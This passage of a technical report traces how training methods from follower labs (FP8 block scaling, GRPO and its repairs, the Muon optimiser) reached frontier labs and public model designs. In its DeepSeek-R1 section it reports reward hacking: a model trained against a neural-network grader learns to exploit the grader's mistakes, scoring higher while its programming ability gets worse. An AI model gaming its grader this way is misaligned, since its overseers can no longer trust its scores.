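DeepSeek built V3's training around such blocks. For activations, it used one scale for every 128 consecutive numbers belonging to one token (a 1 × 128 tile), so a V3 token vector of 7,168 numbers has 56 scales. For weights, it used one scale per 128 × 128 square. The software computes each scale from the block's current values, while the common practice with whole-tensor scales was to estimate it from earlier training steps. Small blocks need less range, so DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 format for gradients too.

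The blocks fit neatly into matrix multiplication. Each entry of the result is a sum of products of activations *x* and weights *w*, which the chip can compute as

Σ *xₖwₖ* ≈ Σ *s_b t_b* (Σ *x̂ₖŵₖ*)

The inner sum runs over the 128 products in block *b*, where *x̂* and *ŵ* are 8-bit values. The outer sum runs over the blocks, and *s_b* and *t_b* undo the scaling. The chip can do nearly all the arithmetic in fast 8-bit hardware and apply the scales once per 128 products.

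The inner sums also lost precision. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H800, keep only about 13 or 14 fractional bits while adding up FP8 products, according to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026). With 14 bits, a running total that has reached 512 can only change in steps of 1/32, and the chip cuts off anything finer. In a DeepSeek test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek solved this by moving the partial sum into ordinary 32-bit registers after every 128 products. The chip has to apply the scales at that point anyway, so the extra precision adds little work.

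DeepSeek kept some parts of the model at higher precision than FP8. Wang and Kantarcioglu list these as the embedding that turns tokens into vectors, the output layer, the router, the normalisation steps and the attention operators. Most of these involve little arithmetic, and a small error in the router can send a token to the wrong expert. DeepSeek also kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights. In BF16, the next value above 1 is 1 + 1/128, so a weight of 1 would never grow if each update added only 0.0001. Peng, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft had found in *FP8-LM* (2023) that an 8-bit master copy made a small model measurably worse.

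### How well it matched 16-bit training

DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. In both, the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 run, which DeepSeek considers within the random variation between runs. Even if the whole 0.25% were real, a lab could make up the difference with about 5% more computing power, based on OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, in which loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of computing power. Models that have already trained on a great deal of text may need a larger increase, since they are harder to improve further.

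DeepSeek did not train a 16-bit version of the full 671-billion-parameter V3 for comparison. Doing so would have at least doubled the training cost. Its larger test therefore used a model about a third of V3's size and about a sixteenth of its training text, and could have missed a gap that appears only late in a long run.

Nvidia supplied part of the missing evidence in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025). MXFP8 is a related format with one scale for every 32 numbers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP8 on 15 trillion tokens stayed within 0.50% of the perplexity of a BF16 model throughout, and matched its scores on other tasks. But Nvidia simulated the format on older chips by rounding numbers to MXFP8 and then multiplying them in BF16. The experiment therefore tests 8-bit rounding over a long run, but not inaccurate addition.

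DeepSeek also published a failed experiment, which may have been as useful to other labs as the recipe itself because it could keep them from trying the same shortcut. DeepSeek used one scaling factor for each 128 × 128 block of gradients, as it did for weights. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way diverged (its training broke down) in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that gradients vary too much between tokens to share a scaling factor.

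DeepSeek did not publish how much time FP8 saved across the whole run, so a leading lab reading its report could not tell how much it stood to gain. V3's chips averaged roughly 330 trillion operations per second, less than the 386 trillion that Peng and colleagues measured for a 175-billion-parameter model in BF16 and the 677 trillion they measured in FP8. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek, because Peng and colleagues used only 128 chips, with faster links, and their model did not have experts spread over many machines. V3 would presumably have been even slower in 16 bits.

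### What the $5.6 million covers

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, of which 2.664 million went to pretraining, 119,000 to extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 to later training. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million by multiplying the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The figure covers only part of the cost of creating the model, though many people took it for the whole. In its report, DeepSeek explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. If experiments used most of DeepSeek's computing power, as Epoch AI finds at other labs, the computing bill alone was more than twice that figure.

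The final run was cheap less because of FP8 than because V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Using all of them would have taken 18 times as much calculation, while FP8 can at best halve the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered the cost an expected result of the industry's usual decline in costs.

### Hiding the communication

The H800 is an export version of Nvidia's H100 that does FP8 arithmetic just as fast but has slower links to other chips. Slow links are a particular handicap for a mixture-of-experts model, because its experts are on different chips and each layer has to send every token's vector to the right chips and bring the results back. DeepSeek sends the vectors out in FP8, which halves the outgoing traffic, and returns the results in BF16.

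DualPipe hides the remaining delay by pairing a batch moving forward through the model with another moving backward to compute gradients. It splits the work for each into attention, sending, expert calculation and returning, so one batch can use the chip's arithmetic units while the other's data is in transit. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processors for communication.

For V4, DeepSeek split the work more finely. The chips handle a layer's experts in waves, and start computing each wave as soon as its data arrives, while the next wave's data is on the way. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this made inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap, and that DeepSeek tested the scheme on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

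DeepSeek also calculated how fast the links must be to hide communication behind computation. Let *h* be the length of a token's vector and *d* the inner width of an expert, which is 3,072 in V4-Pro. Processing a token in one expert takes 6*hd* operations and moves 3*h* bytes, one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte. Each gigabyte per second of link speed is therefore enough to hide the communication for 6.1 trillion operations per second, and anything faster brings little benefit. A lab with faster links already spends less time on communication, so it would gain less than DeepSeek from hiding it.

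### How much was new

Researchers had been training small networks with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) since 2018, according to *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023). Several versions of the format soon competed, and *Unit Scaling* (2023) mentions one from the carmaker Tesla. By 2022, Micikevicius and colleagues had scaled up to a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Three-quarters of the way through training, its perplexity was 6.68 in FP8 and 6.65 in BF16. That is a 0.24% gap in loss, almost exactly DeepSeek's upper limit two years later. But they simulated FP8 on 16-bit hardware, so they could not have encountered Hopper's inaccurate addition.

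Peng and colleagues ran FP8 on H100s in 2023 and released their code. They went further than DeepSeek in some ways, exchanging gradients between chips in 8 bits, where DeepSeek kept its gradients in 32, and cutting the optimiser's memory from 16 bytes per parameter to six. Their 13-billion-parameter model averaged 60.4% on a set of language tasks, compared with 61.0% for the same model trained in 16 bits. They reported that FP8 made training their 175-billion-parameter model 75% faster. With the same number of examples per chip at a time, it was only 21% faster, and the rest of the gain came from using the freed memory to process four times as many. They trained that model on 40 billion tokens, which was enough to measure speed but not to show that FP8 was safe for a full run.

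Scaling in small blocks was public too. In 2023, an industry group published the microscaling formats, in which 32 numbers share a scale, and in March 2024 Nvidia announced that its next chips would support them. DeepSeek acknowledged that its method was similar. At least one closed lab had also used FP8 for a large training run. In November 2023, the startup Inflection announced that it had trained Inflection-2 in FP8 on 5,000 H100s, with about three times the computation V3 later needed, but it did not explain its method.

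DeepSeek's contribution was to make block scaling work on chips that had no hardware for it, correct the addition error with little extra computation, and show that the whole system worked throughout a training run of 14.8 trillion tokens. It later released DeepGEMM, the software that does the multiplications. The training run was valuable evidence for a lab that still trained in BF16 for fear of wasting a large run. But the leaders probably had something comparable by December 2024, since they had thousands of H100s and two years of public FP8 research. Meta used FP8 for Llama 4 a few months later, but it could have started from the same earlier work, so this does not establish that it learned from DeepSeek.

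### From eight bits to four

Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones. The 4-bit format E2M1 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. In Nvidia's version, NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, and the whole tensor has an additional 32-bit scale.

For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 model trained using methods that DeepSeek and Nvidia had published. Less than a year after the V3 report, Nvidia, one of the leaders' main suppliers, was using DeepSeek's methods in its baseline.

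Simple rounding is too crude for 4-bit training, so Nvidia took several precautions:

- It kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, most of them near the end of the network.
- It used 16 × 16 blocks for weights, so that the forward and backward passes work with the same rounded values.
- It mixed groups of 16 numbers before computing the weight gradients, which spreads an outlier over the group. The mixing cancels out in the product.
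- It rounded gradients up or down at random, with odds that make the average correct. For example, 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 once.

Removing any of these made the loss worse. With all of them, the loss stayed within 1% of FP8's for most of the run, but the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% towards the end, as training moved to smaller updates. By the same scaling law, closing a 1.5% gap would take about 35% more computing power, a large part of what the faster arithmetic saves. Scores on other tasks suffered less. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% and 62.62%), but the 4-bit model did worse on programming (56.67% against 59.52%). Nvidia narrowed the gap in loss by switching to BF16 for the last phase.

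Researchers have since narrowed the gap to BF16, though on smaller models or with less text. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduces it from 0.939% to 0.588%, with models of up to seven billion parameters. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained on a trillion tokens. The gap was below 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and below 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model. When they put every layer of the smaller model into 4 bits, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens.

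Agrusa and colleagues also found that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion training tokens. A lab therefore cannot choose a recipe from short, cheap tests, so the published results of a long run are more valuable to competitors than the underlying idea, which they could often have found in earlier papers.

DeepSeek has been more cautious with 4-bit numbers. It introduced them into V4 only after pretraining, for the expert weights and part of the lightning indexer. OpenAI had done the same with the expert weights in its open gpt-oss models. In this stage of V4's training, the software rounds the 32-bit master weights to 4 bits, then converts them to FP8 for the calculation. The conversion to FP8 loses no information, because the E4M3 format has two more exponent bits than the 4-bit format, enough to absorb the differences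 between the 4-bit blocks' scales. DeepSeek could therefore train the model to tolerate 4-bit weights without changing its FP8 training software. Existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers, so the benefit for the experts so far is lower memory use.

### Using the recipe on other chips

Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek matched each of V3's design decisions to the limits of its hardware. For FP8, that hardware was very close to what the leaders had. Export rules had slowed the H800's links to other chips but not its FP8 arithmetic, and the H100 adds up products with the same limited precision. In early 2025, a leader with H100s could have used the FP8 recipe almost as published.

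On Blackwell, parts of DeepSeek's recipe are unnecessary or have to change. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* cites measurements showing that the chip's ordinary FP8 addition keeps 25 fractional bits, which would remove the reason for moving sums every 128 products. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for the chip's block-scaled instructions, in which the hardware itself applies a scale to each block of 32 numbers. Nvidia's training library still offers larger blocks like DeepSeek's, but on Blackwell it emulates them with MXFP8 and accepts only scales that are powers of two. A lab that buys these chips gets fine-grained scaling from Nvidia whether or not anyone there has read DeepSeek's report, so its use of the technique would be weak evidence that it learned from DeepSeek.

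Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, and the first TPU with native FP8 arithmetic, Ironwood, appeared only in 2025. DeepSeek's multiplication software does not run on TPUs, and the 128-product interval corrects a flaw in an Nvidia chip. The more general findings should carry over, such as keeping the router at high precision and not letting gradients from different tokens share a scale. But the best block size depends on how a chip's matrix units work, so Google would have to repeat much of the testing. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and would have to do this for each.

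## Published experiments on reinforcement learning and optimisers

Follower labs have also published changes to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts, and to optimisers, which determine how each training step changes the model's parameters. Most of these methods take few lines of code and do not depend on a particular chip, so a leader could test one within days of reading about it. They are also hard to trace, because many groups have revised them in turn.

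### Grading answers against each other

A reinforcement-learning algorithm has to determine how much credit to give each answer. A correct answer to a hard question should change the model much more than a correct answer to an easy one, which the model would usually get right anyway. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, does this with a second network, the value model. At each point in an answer, the value model predicts the final reward, and training reinforces whatever turns out better than predicted.

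The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computing power. It is also hard to train. Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that typically only the last token of an answer receives a reward, so the value model has to predict the outcome from unfinished text. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek adds that a model often contradicts its earlier steps during long reasoning, which makes it hard to predict how an answer will end from how it starts.

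DeepSeek had already removed the value model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and the average score of those answers replaces the value model's prediction. If the scores are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the advantage of answer *i* is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets two right, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely. With seven correct answers out of eight, each of them would get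 only +0.38, and the single mistake would get −2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the saving as holding two models in memory instead of three. The two are the model in training and a frozen reference copy, which keeps the trained model from drifting too far. In exchange, the model in training has to write many more answers per question, because comparing those answers with each other is the only source of information.

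GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs less memory and computing time. When DeepSeek compared them on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO once DeepSeek had tuned that setting carefully. A leader that had used PPO for years would therefore probably have gained little accuracy by switching.

### What DeepSeek-R1 found

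R1 made GRPO famous. DeepSeek's main experiment, R1-Zero, started from the base version of V3, which had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Software graded the results by comparing final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and running programs against test cases. It also rewarded the model for laying out its reasoning in the required format, but did not grade the content of that reasoning.

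R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, according to the paper's revised text. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer during training, and words that signal checking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common.

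R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added edited examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics test, only two points more than R1-Zero and close to the 79.2% scored by OpenAI's o1. Nearly all of its mathematical ability therefore came from practice with automatic grading. The extra stages did more for general helpfulness, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 24.7% to 87.6%. The whole project took 147,000 hours on H800 chips, about 5% of what V3 needed, at an estimated cost of $294,000.

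DeepSeek also disclosed problems with using neural networks as graders. It did not use them to grade reasoning, because a model that trains against such a grader for long enough learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. It had to use one to grade helpfulness, which software cannot check, but did so only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps. In one test, the grader's scores for the model kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

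R1's findings may not have been new to every leader. OpenAI had released o1 four months before R1, and has said that R1 repeated ideas OpenAI had already found. A lab without its own reasoning model could learn much more from R1, namely that a strong base model and a supply of checkable questions were enough to build one, and that the extra training cost little.

### Repairs by ByteDance, MiniMax and Alibaba

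Labs soon had difficulty reproducing R1. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports that a first GRPO run on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B reached 30% on AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported with the same base model. The paper concludes that the R1 paper probably left out critical details.

One cause was clipping, a safeguard that GRPO inherited from PPO. The training software collects a large batch of answers and then updates the model several times, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote the answers. For each token, the software computes the ratio

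ρ = current probability / probability when the model wrote the answer

Once ρ rises above 1 + ε for a token in a good answer, or falls below 1 − ε for one in a bad answer, that token no longer affects the update. This limits how much the model changes based on old answers.

With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping takes effect. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, so clipping never restricts its rise. Training therefore barely reinforces rare choices compared with common ones. The model's answers to a question become nearly identical, and GRPO, which learns by comparing them, has almost nothing to learn from. To counter this, ByteDance raised ε for the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower limit unchanged.

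DAPO also replaces questions whose answers in a group are all right or all wrong, gives every token the same weight so that long answers count for more, and softens the penalty for answers that run out of space. Together these changes raised the AIME score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The largest improvement, from 42% to 50%, came when the researchers added the step that replaces uninformative questions. Finding replacements requires generating extra answers, so halving the number of training steps does not halve the computation.

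DeepSeek may already have known about the clipping problem. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* gives ε = 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, which lets a token become 11 times as likely before clipping. It says that lower values can discard the learning signal from many tokens. If this was one of the missing details, ByteDance had to rediscover something another follower already knew.

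MiniMax also found clipping harmful, but for a different reason (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025). The base model seldom wrote words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in a line of reasoning. Their ratios therefore jumped after the first update, and clipping excluded them from the rest of the 16 updates that MiniMax made on each batch. MiniMax found that DAPO's higher clipping limit did not help enough.

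MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, limits how much a token counts without ever dropping it. Each token pushes the model in the direction that makes that token more likely, with a weight of

min(ρ, cap) × *A*

If a token in a good answer has become three times as likely as it was when the answer was sampled, GRPO would drop it from the update, while CISPO with a cap of 2 would still give it twice the normal weight. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half the steps. M1's full reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, which cost $534,700 to rent.

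MiniMax also found that the program that generated the answers and the program that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorted ρ and stopped the rewards from rising. Doing the last layer's arithmetic in 32-bit numbers solved this.

Alibaba's Qwen team went further and stopped using a separate ratio for each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a ratio based on a single sampled token is too noisy to correct anything, and that the noise builds up over long answers until the model collapses, often irreversibly. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each update changed about 10% of the experts that the router picked for the same answer, which made the ratios fluctuate sharply. The team had previously recorded the router's choices and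 forced the model to reuse them, but this took extra memory and communication.

In the new method, GSPO, the software computes one ratio for an answer of *T* tokens, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

*s* = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/*T*)

If one token in a 10,000-token answer becomes three times as likely and the others stay the same, *s* is only 1.0001. The software keeps or drops whole answers according to *s*, and gives every token in an answer the same weight. GSPO learned faster than GRPO in the team's tests, even though it dropped about a hundred times as many tokens. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

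Researchers still disagree about why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment with the same Qwen3 model that kept GSPO's clipping but stopped weighting the answers by *s*. The learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped, which suggests that the clipping accounts for the improvement. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a long piece of reasoning as one block, and proposes corrections for segments of it instead. A lab can benefit from a published method even if its inventors are wrong about why it works.

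### Meta's comparison

By the summer of 2025, labs could choose among several algorithms that had each beaten GRPO in their inventors' own tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared them under equal conditions. The work took place at Meta, with co-authors from four universities and the startup Periodic Labs, and used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. All of the reinforcement learning for MiniMax's M1 took about 258,000 hours (three weeks on 512 chips), and those chips were slower.

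A short test can be misleading, because a method that improves quickly may level off early. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each run. If *R* is the share of questions the model gets right after *C* hours of chip time, and *R*₀ is its share at the start, then

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *A* (no longer the advantage of an answer) is the ceiling that the run approaches, *C*_mid is the chip time at which it has made half of its possible gain, and *B* describes how steeply it climbs. Researchers can fit the curve to the early part of a run to predict the rest, so they can compare ceilings without continuing every run until it reaches its ceiling.

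The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 16 answers per question, and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems. They changed one component at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 hours. MiniMax's CISPO and Alibaba's GSPO both reached much higher ceilings than DAPO, and the researchers chose CISPO because it finished slightly ahead of GSPO. MiniMax's 32-bit fix had an even clearer effect, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

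Their final recipe, ScaleRL, contains both of MiniMax's ideas, and they say it only combines existing methods. It skips uninformative questions, as ByteDance had done, and cuts off overlong reasoning, as Zhipu and Alibaba had done. It also keeps generating answers while training continues, as the French company Mistral had done. ScaleRL had a higher ceiling than the full recipes of DeepSeek, ByteDance, Mistral and MiniMax. In its largest run, of 100,000 hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. A shorter run on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, was just as predictable.

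But the choice of algorithm mattered less in the finished recipe than in the first tests. When Khatri and colleagues restored DAPO's loss function and changed nothing else, the ceiling stayed about the same and *B* fell from 2.01 to 1.77. If both versions reached their halfway points after the same amount of chip time, the DAPO version would need about 16% more chip time to make 90% of its possible gain. The 32-bit fix also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the finished recipe, though it still helped Scout. CISPO's remaining advantages were somewhat faster learning and less sensitivity to the exact clipping setting.

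This is the clearest documented case of a large American company taking up a small Chinese lab's method. MiniMax published CISPO in June 2025, and four months later Meta published its comparison, which credited MiniMax. But Meta was itself a follower at the time. It had far more chips than MiniMax, but its openly released Llama 4 models trailed those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. ScaleRL was also a research recipe, and Meta's experiments with it don't show that Meta used it to train a product. The frontier leaders could read the results of 400,000 hours of testing for free, but they haven't said whether they learned anything new from them.

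### Muon, from a speed contest to DeepSeek-V4

The optimiser Muon has a longer and more tangled history. For years nearly every lab used AdamW, an optimiser that handles each parameter separately, dividing its average gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. It takes the running average of the gradients, *M*, which any matrix allows one to write as

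*M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

The numbers in Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly *M* acts in each of several independent directions. Muon replaces them all with 1, which makes the update *UV*ᵀ.

Suppose *M* is a matrix with the rows (5.1, 4.9) and (4.9, 5.1). It has a strength of 10 when its two inputs are equal and 0.2 when they are opposite. If the gradients have been steady, AdamW turns all four entries into roughly 1, which changes the strengths to 2 and 0 and removes the weaker direction. Muon produces the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a strength of 1 in both directions. With Muon, patterns that appear only faintly in the gradients therefore still change the model.

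Computing *U* and *V* exactly for every matrix would be slow, so Muon approximates the result using Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only a few matrix multiplications. In its simplest form, each round turns a singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a faster, rougher version with five rounds.

Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, developed the Muon optimiser in 2024 for a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) published it in a blog post, *Muon*, with free code. It improved the contest record by a factor of 1.35, and varunneal, who has written about the record runs, reports that the time has since fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2 as contestants refined the method. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge a connection to Shampoo, an optimiser that Google researchers published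 in 2018. Jordan later joined OpenAI.

A contest with a 124-million-parameter model could not show that Muon was safe to use on a large one. In early 2025, Moonshot adapted it for larger models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights so that they cannot grow without limit, and adjusted the size of the updates. The second change was necessary because the typical entry of *UV*ᵀ depends on the matrix's size. It is 1/32 for a square matrix 1,024 wide and 1/64 for one 4,096 wide, so without the adjustment larger matrices would get smaller updates. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens and released it with checkpoints from the middle of training.

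In *Dion* (2025), Microsoft researchers doubted that Muon could scale to much larger models. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Muon would in theory add only 0.5% to the computation, but existing software made many chips repeat the same work. A few months later, Moonshot nevertheless used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

K2 needed another fix because, with Muon, the attention scores (the products of queries and keys) could grow so large that training became unstable. Moonshot modified Muon to create MuonClip, which *muon muonclip* (chizkidd, 2026) describes as pioneering. After an update, the training software checks the largest score in each attention head. If that score exceeds a limit, the software shrinks the weights that produce the head's queries and keys. For example, with a limit of 100 and a score of 400, it would halve both sets of weights, which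 divides the score by four.

DeepSeek switched to the Muon optimiser for V4, citing faster learning and better stability. *DeepSeek-V4* credits both Jordan's group and Moonshot. DeepSeek kept AdamW for a few parts of the model, such as the embedding and the output layer, and rescaled Muon's updates to reuse its old AdamW settings. It did not need Moonshot's clipping, because V4 keeps attention scores from growing too large by normalising queries and cached entries before comparing them.

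Independent tests support the switch, with some reservations. At Stanford, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that Muon and similar methods were 30 to 40% faster than a well-tuned AdamW, counted in training steps, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Muon led with moderate amounts of training text, but another optimiser, SOAP, overtook it when there was eight times as much. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on larger models, of 30 and 72 billion parameters. Unlike AdamW, Muon also kept improving as the researchers processed more text in each step. Processing more text per step lets a lab use more chips at once, so the leaders, who have the most chips, may gain more from Muon than the followers who proved it.

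### Why Muon is hard to call flow-back

If OpenAI announced that it trains its models with Muon, that would be weak evidence that it had learned from a follower. It could have got the method from Jordan, who works there, from his original post or from Moonshot's papers, or it could have developed something similar from Google's earlier work. Nvidia also supports Muon in its training software, so a lab can adopt it through its chip supplier. *Muon-LoGo* (2026), one of the latest refinements, cites Jordan's post alongside work from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Microsoft.

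The reinforcement-learning methods also have mixed origins. DeepSeek derived GRPO from OpenAI's PPO. ByteDance fixed problems in GRPO using a model from Alibaba, and MiniMax compared its own fix, CISPO, with ByteDance's on the same model. Khatri and colleagues trace CISPO's central idea, a cap on the importance-sampling ratio, to a 2008 statistics paper. Almost every contributor was a follower, a university or an individual, but this work started at OpenAI, now one of the leaders.

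As with mixtures of experts, a distinctive detail would be better evidence. If a leader disclosed that it limits attention scores by shrinking the query and key weights, that would suggest it got the technique from Moonshot. Followers may also have helped the leaders most with such details. OpenAI has Muon's inventor on its staff, but it could still have learned from Moonshot which parts of the method failed in a very large model, and so avoided a failed run.

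## Adoption visible in public model designs, papers and code

Distinctive details of this kind are easiest to find in the configuration files released with model weights and in the citations of technical reports. These sources work well for tracing which methods followers use, because followers often release the weights of their best models. OpenAI and Google have released weights only for models smaller than their flagships, and Anthropic has released none.

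### Nine public designs

The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with eight later models, most of which appear in Raschka's survey of open designs. The newest is Beam, which the American company Reflection AI describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Several of the models use sliding windows, so some of their layers read only a fixed number of recent tokens. A shared expert processes every token, alongside the experts the router picks for that token.

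| Model | Attention | Experts in each MoE layer | Number format | Followers credited for the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | MLA | 256 small, 8 picked, 1 shared | FP8 training | DeepSeek's own earlier work |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b (Aug 2025) | GQA, with 128-token windows in half the layers | 128, 4 picked | 4-bit expert weights | Two small companies (word position) |
| Google Gemma 4 26B (Apr 2026) | GQA, with 1,024-token windows in five layers of six | 128 small, 8 picked, 1 shared | 16-bit, plus 4-bit versions | None |
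| Meta Llama 4 Maverick (Apr 2025) | GQA | 128 large, 1 picked, 1 shared | FP8 training | None in the launch post |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Nano (Dec 2025) | Mostly Mamba-2, some GQA | 128 small, 6 picked, 1 shared | 16-bit, plus an FP8 version | DeepSeek (load balancing) |
| Mistral Large 3 (Dec 2025) | MLA | Half as many as V3, twice as large | FP8 and 4-bit versions | No technical report |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 (Jul 2025) | MLA | 384 small, 8 picked, 1 shared | FP8 weights | DeepSeek |
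| Zhipu GLM-5 (Feb 2026) | MLA with DSA | 256 small, 8 picked, 1 shared | 16-bit, plus an FP8 version | DeepSeek |
| Reflection Beam (Nov 2026) | GQA, with 512-token windows in five layers of six | 256 small, 8 picked | FP8 and 4-bit for serving | DeepSeek (experts) |

Only gpt-oss and Gemma 4 come from frontier leaders. Neither uses MLA, and neither OpenAI nor Google credits DeepSeek with any part of the design.

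### What gpt-oss shows about OpenAI

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a 20-billion-parameter version, which give the best public view of how a leader builds a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites a published source for nearly every component. Google's researchers developed the mixture of experts and grouped-query attention. The alternation of full and windowed attention layers follows OpenAI's own GPT-3, from 2020. None of the card's 35 references is a model report from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Meta.

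Two of the references do point to flow-back, but from much smaller companies. Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, published rotary position embedding in 2021. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had used learned position vectors, so OpenAI probably did not have the rotary method before Su's group published it. OpenAI now uses it in gpt-oss and extends its range to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the rotation angles. Researchers at Nous Research, a small American developer of open models, and elsewhere published YaRN in 2023. OpenAI doesn't report how much either technique improved its models. But if companies this small count as follower labs, both are better documented cases of flow-back to a leader than anything from DeepSeek.

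OpenAI did not need MLA because its older methods already gave it a small cache. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has eight key-value heads of 64 numbers, so it stores 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers per token. Half the layers keep only the latest 128 tokens, so in a long conversation the average is about 512 numbers per token per layer, slightly less than the 576 in DeepSeek-V3. With 36 layers and 16-bit numbers, the cache grows by 37 kilobytes per token, compared with 70 for V3. The two designs do not preserve the same information, because half of OpenAI's layers discard older tokens.

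The model also lacks the most recognisable features of DeepSeek's experts. It has no shared expert, and the 20-billion-parameter version has 32 large experts per layer, while a comparable Qwen3 model has 128 small ones. The training data stops in June 2024, a month after DeepSeek introduced MLA in V2, so OpenAI may have settled the design too early to test DeepSeek's ideas.

Some of the visible influence could have gone from OpenAI to the followers. OpenAI released gpt-oss with 4-bit expert weights eight months before DeepSeek did the same with V4. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025, combines a 128-token attention window like OpenAI's with the five-to-one ratio of windowed to full-attention layers that Google had used in Gemma 3.

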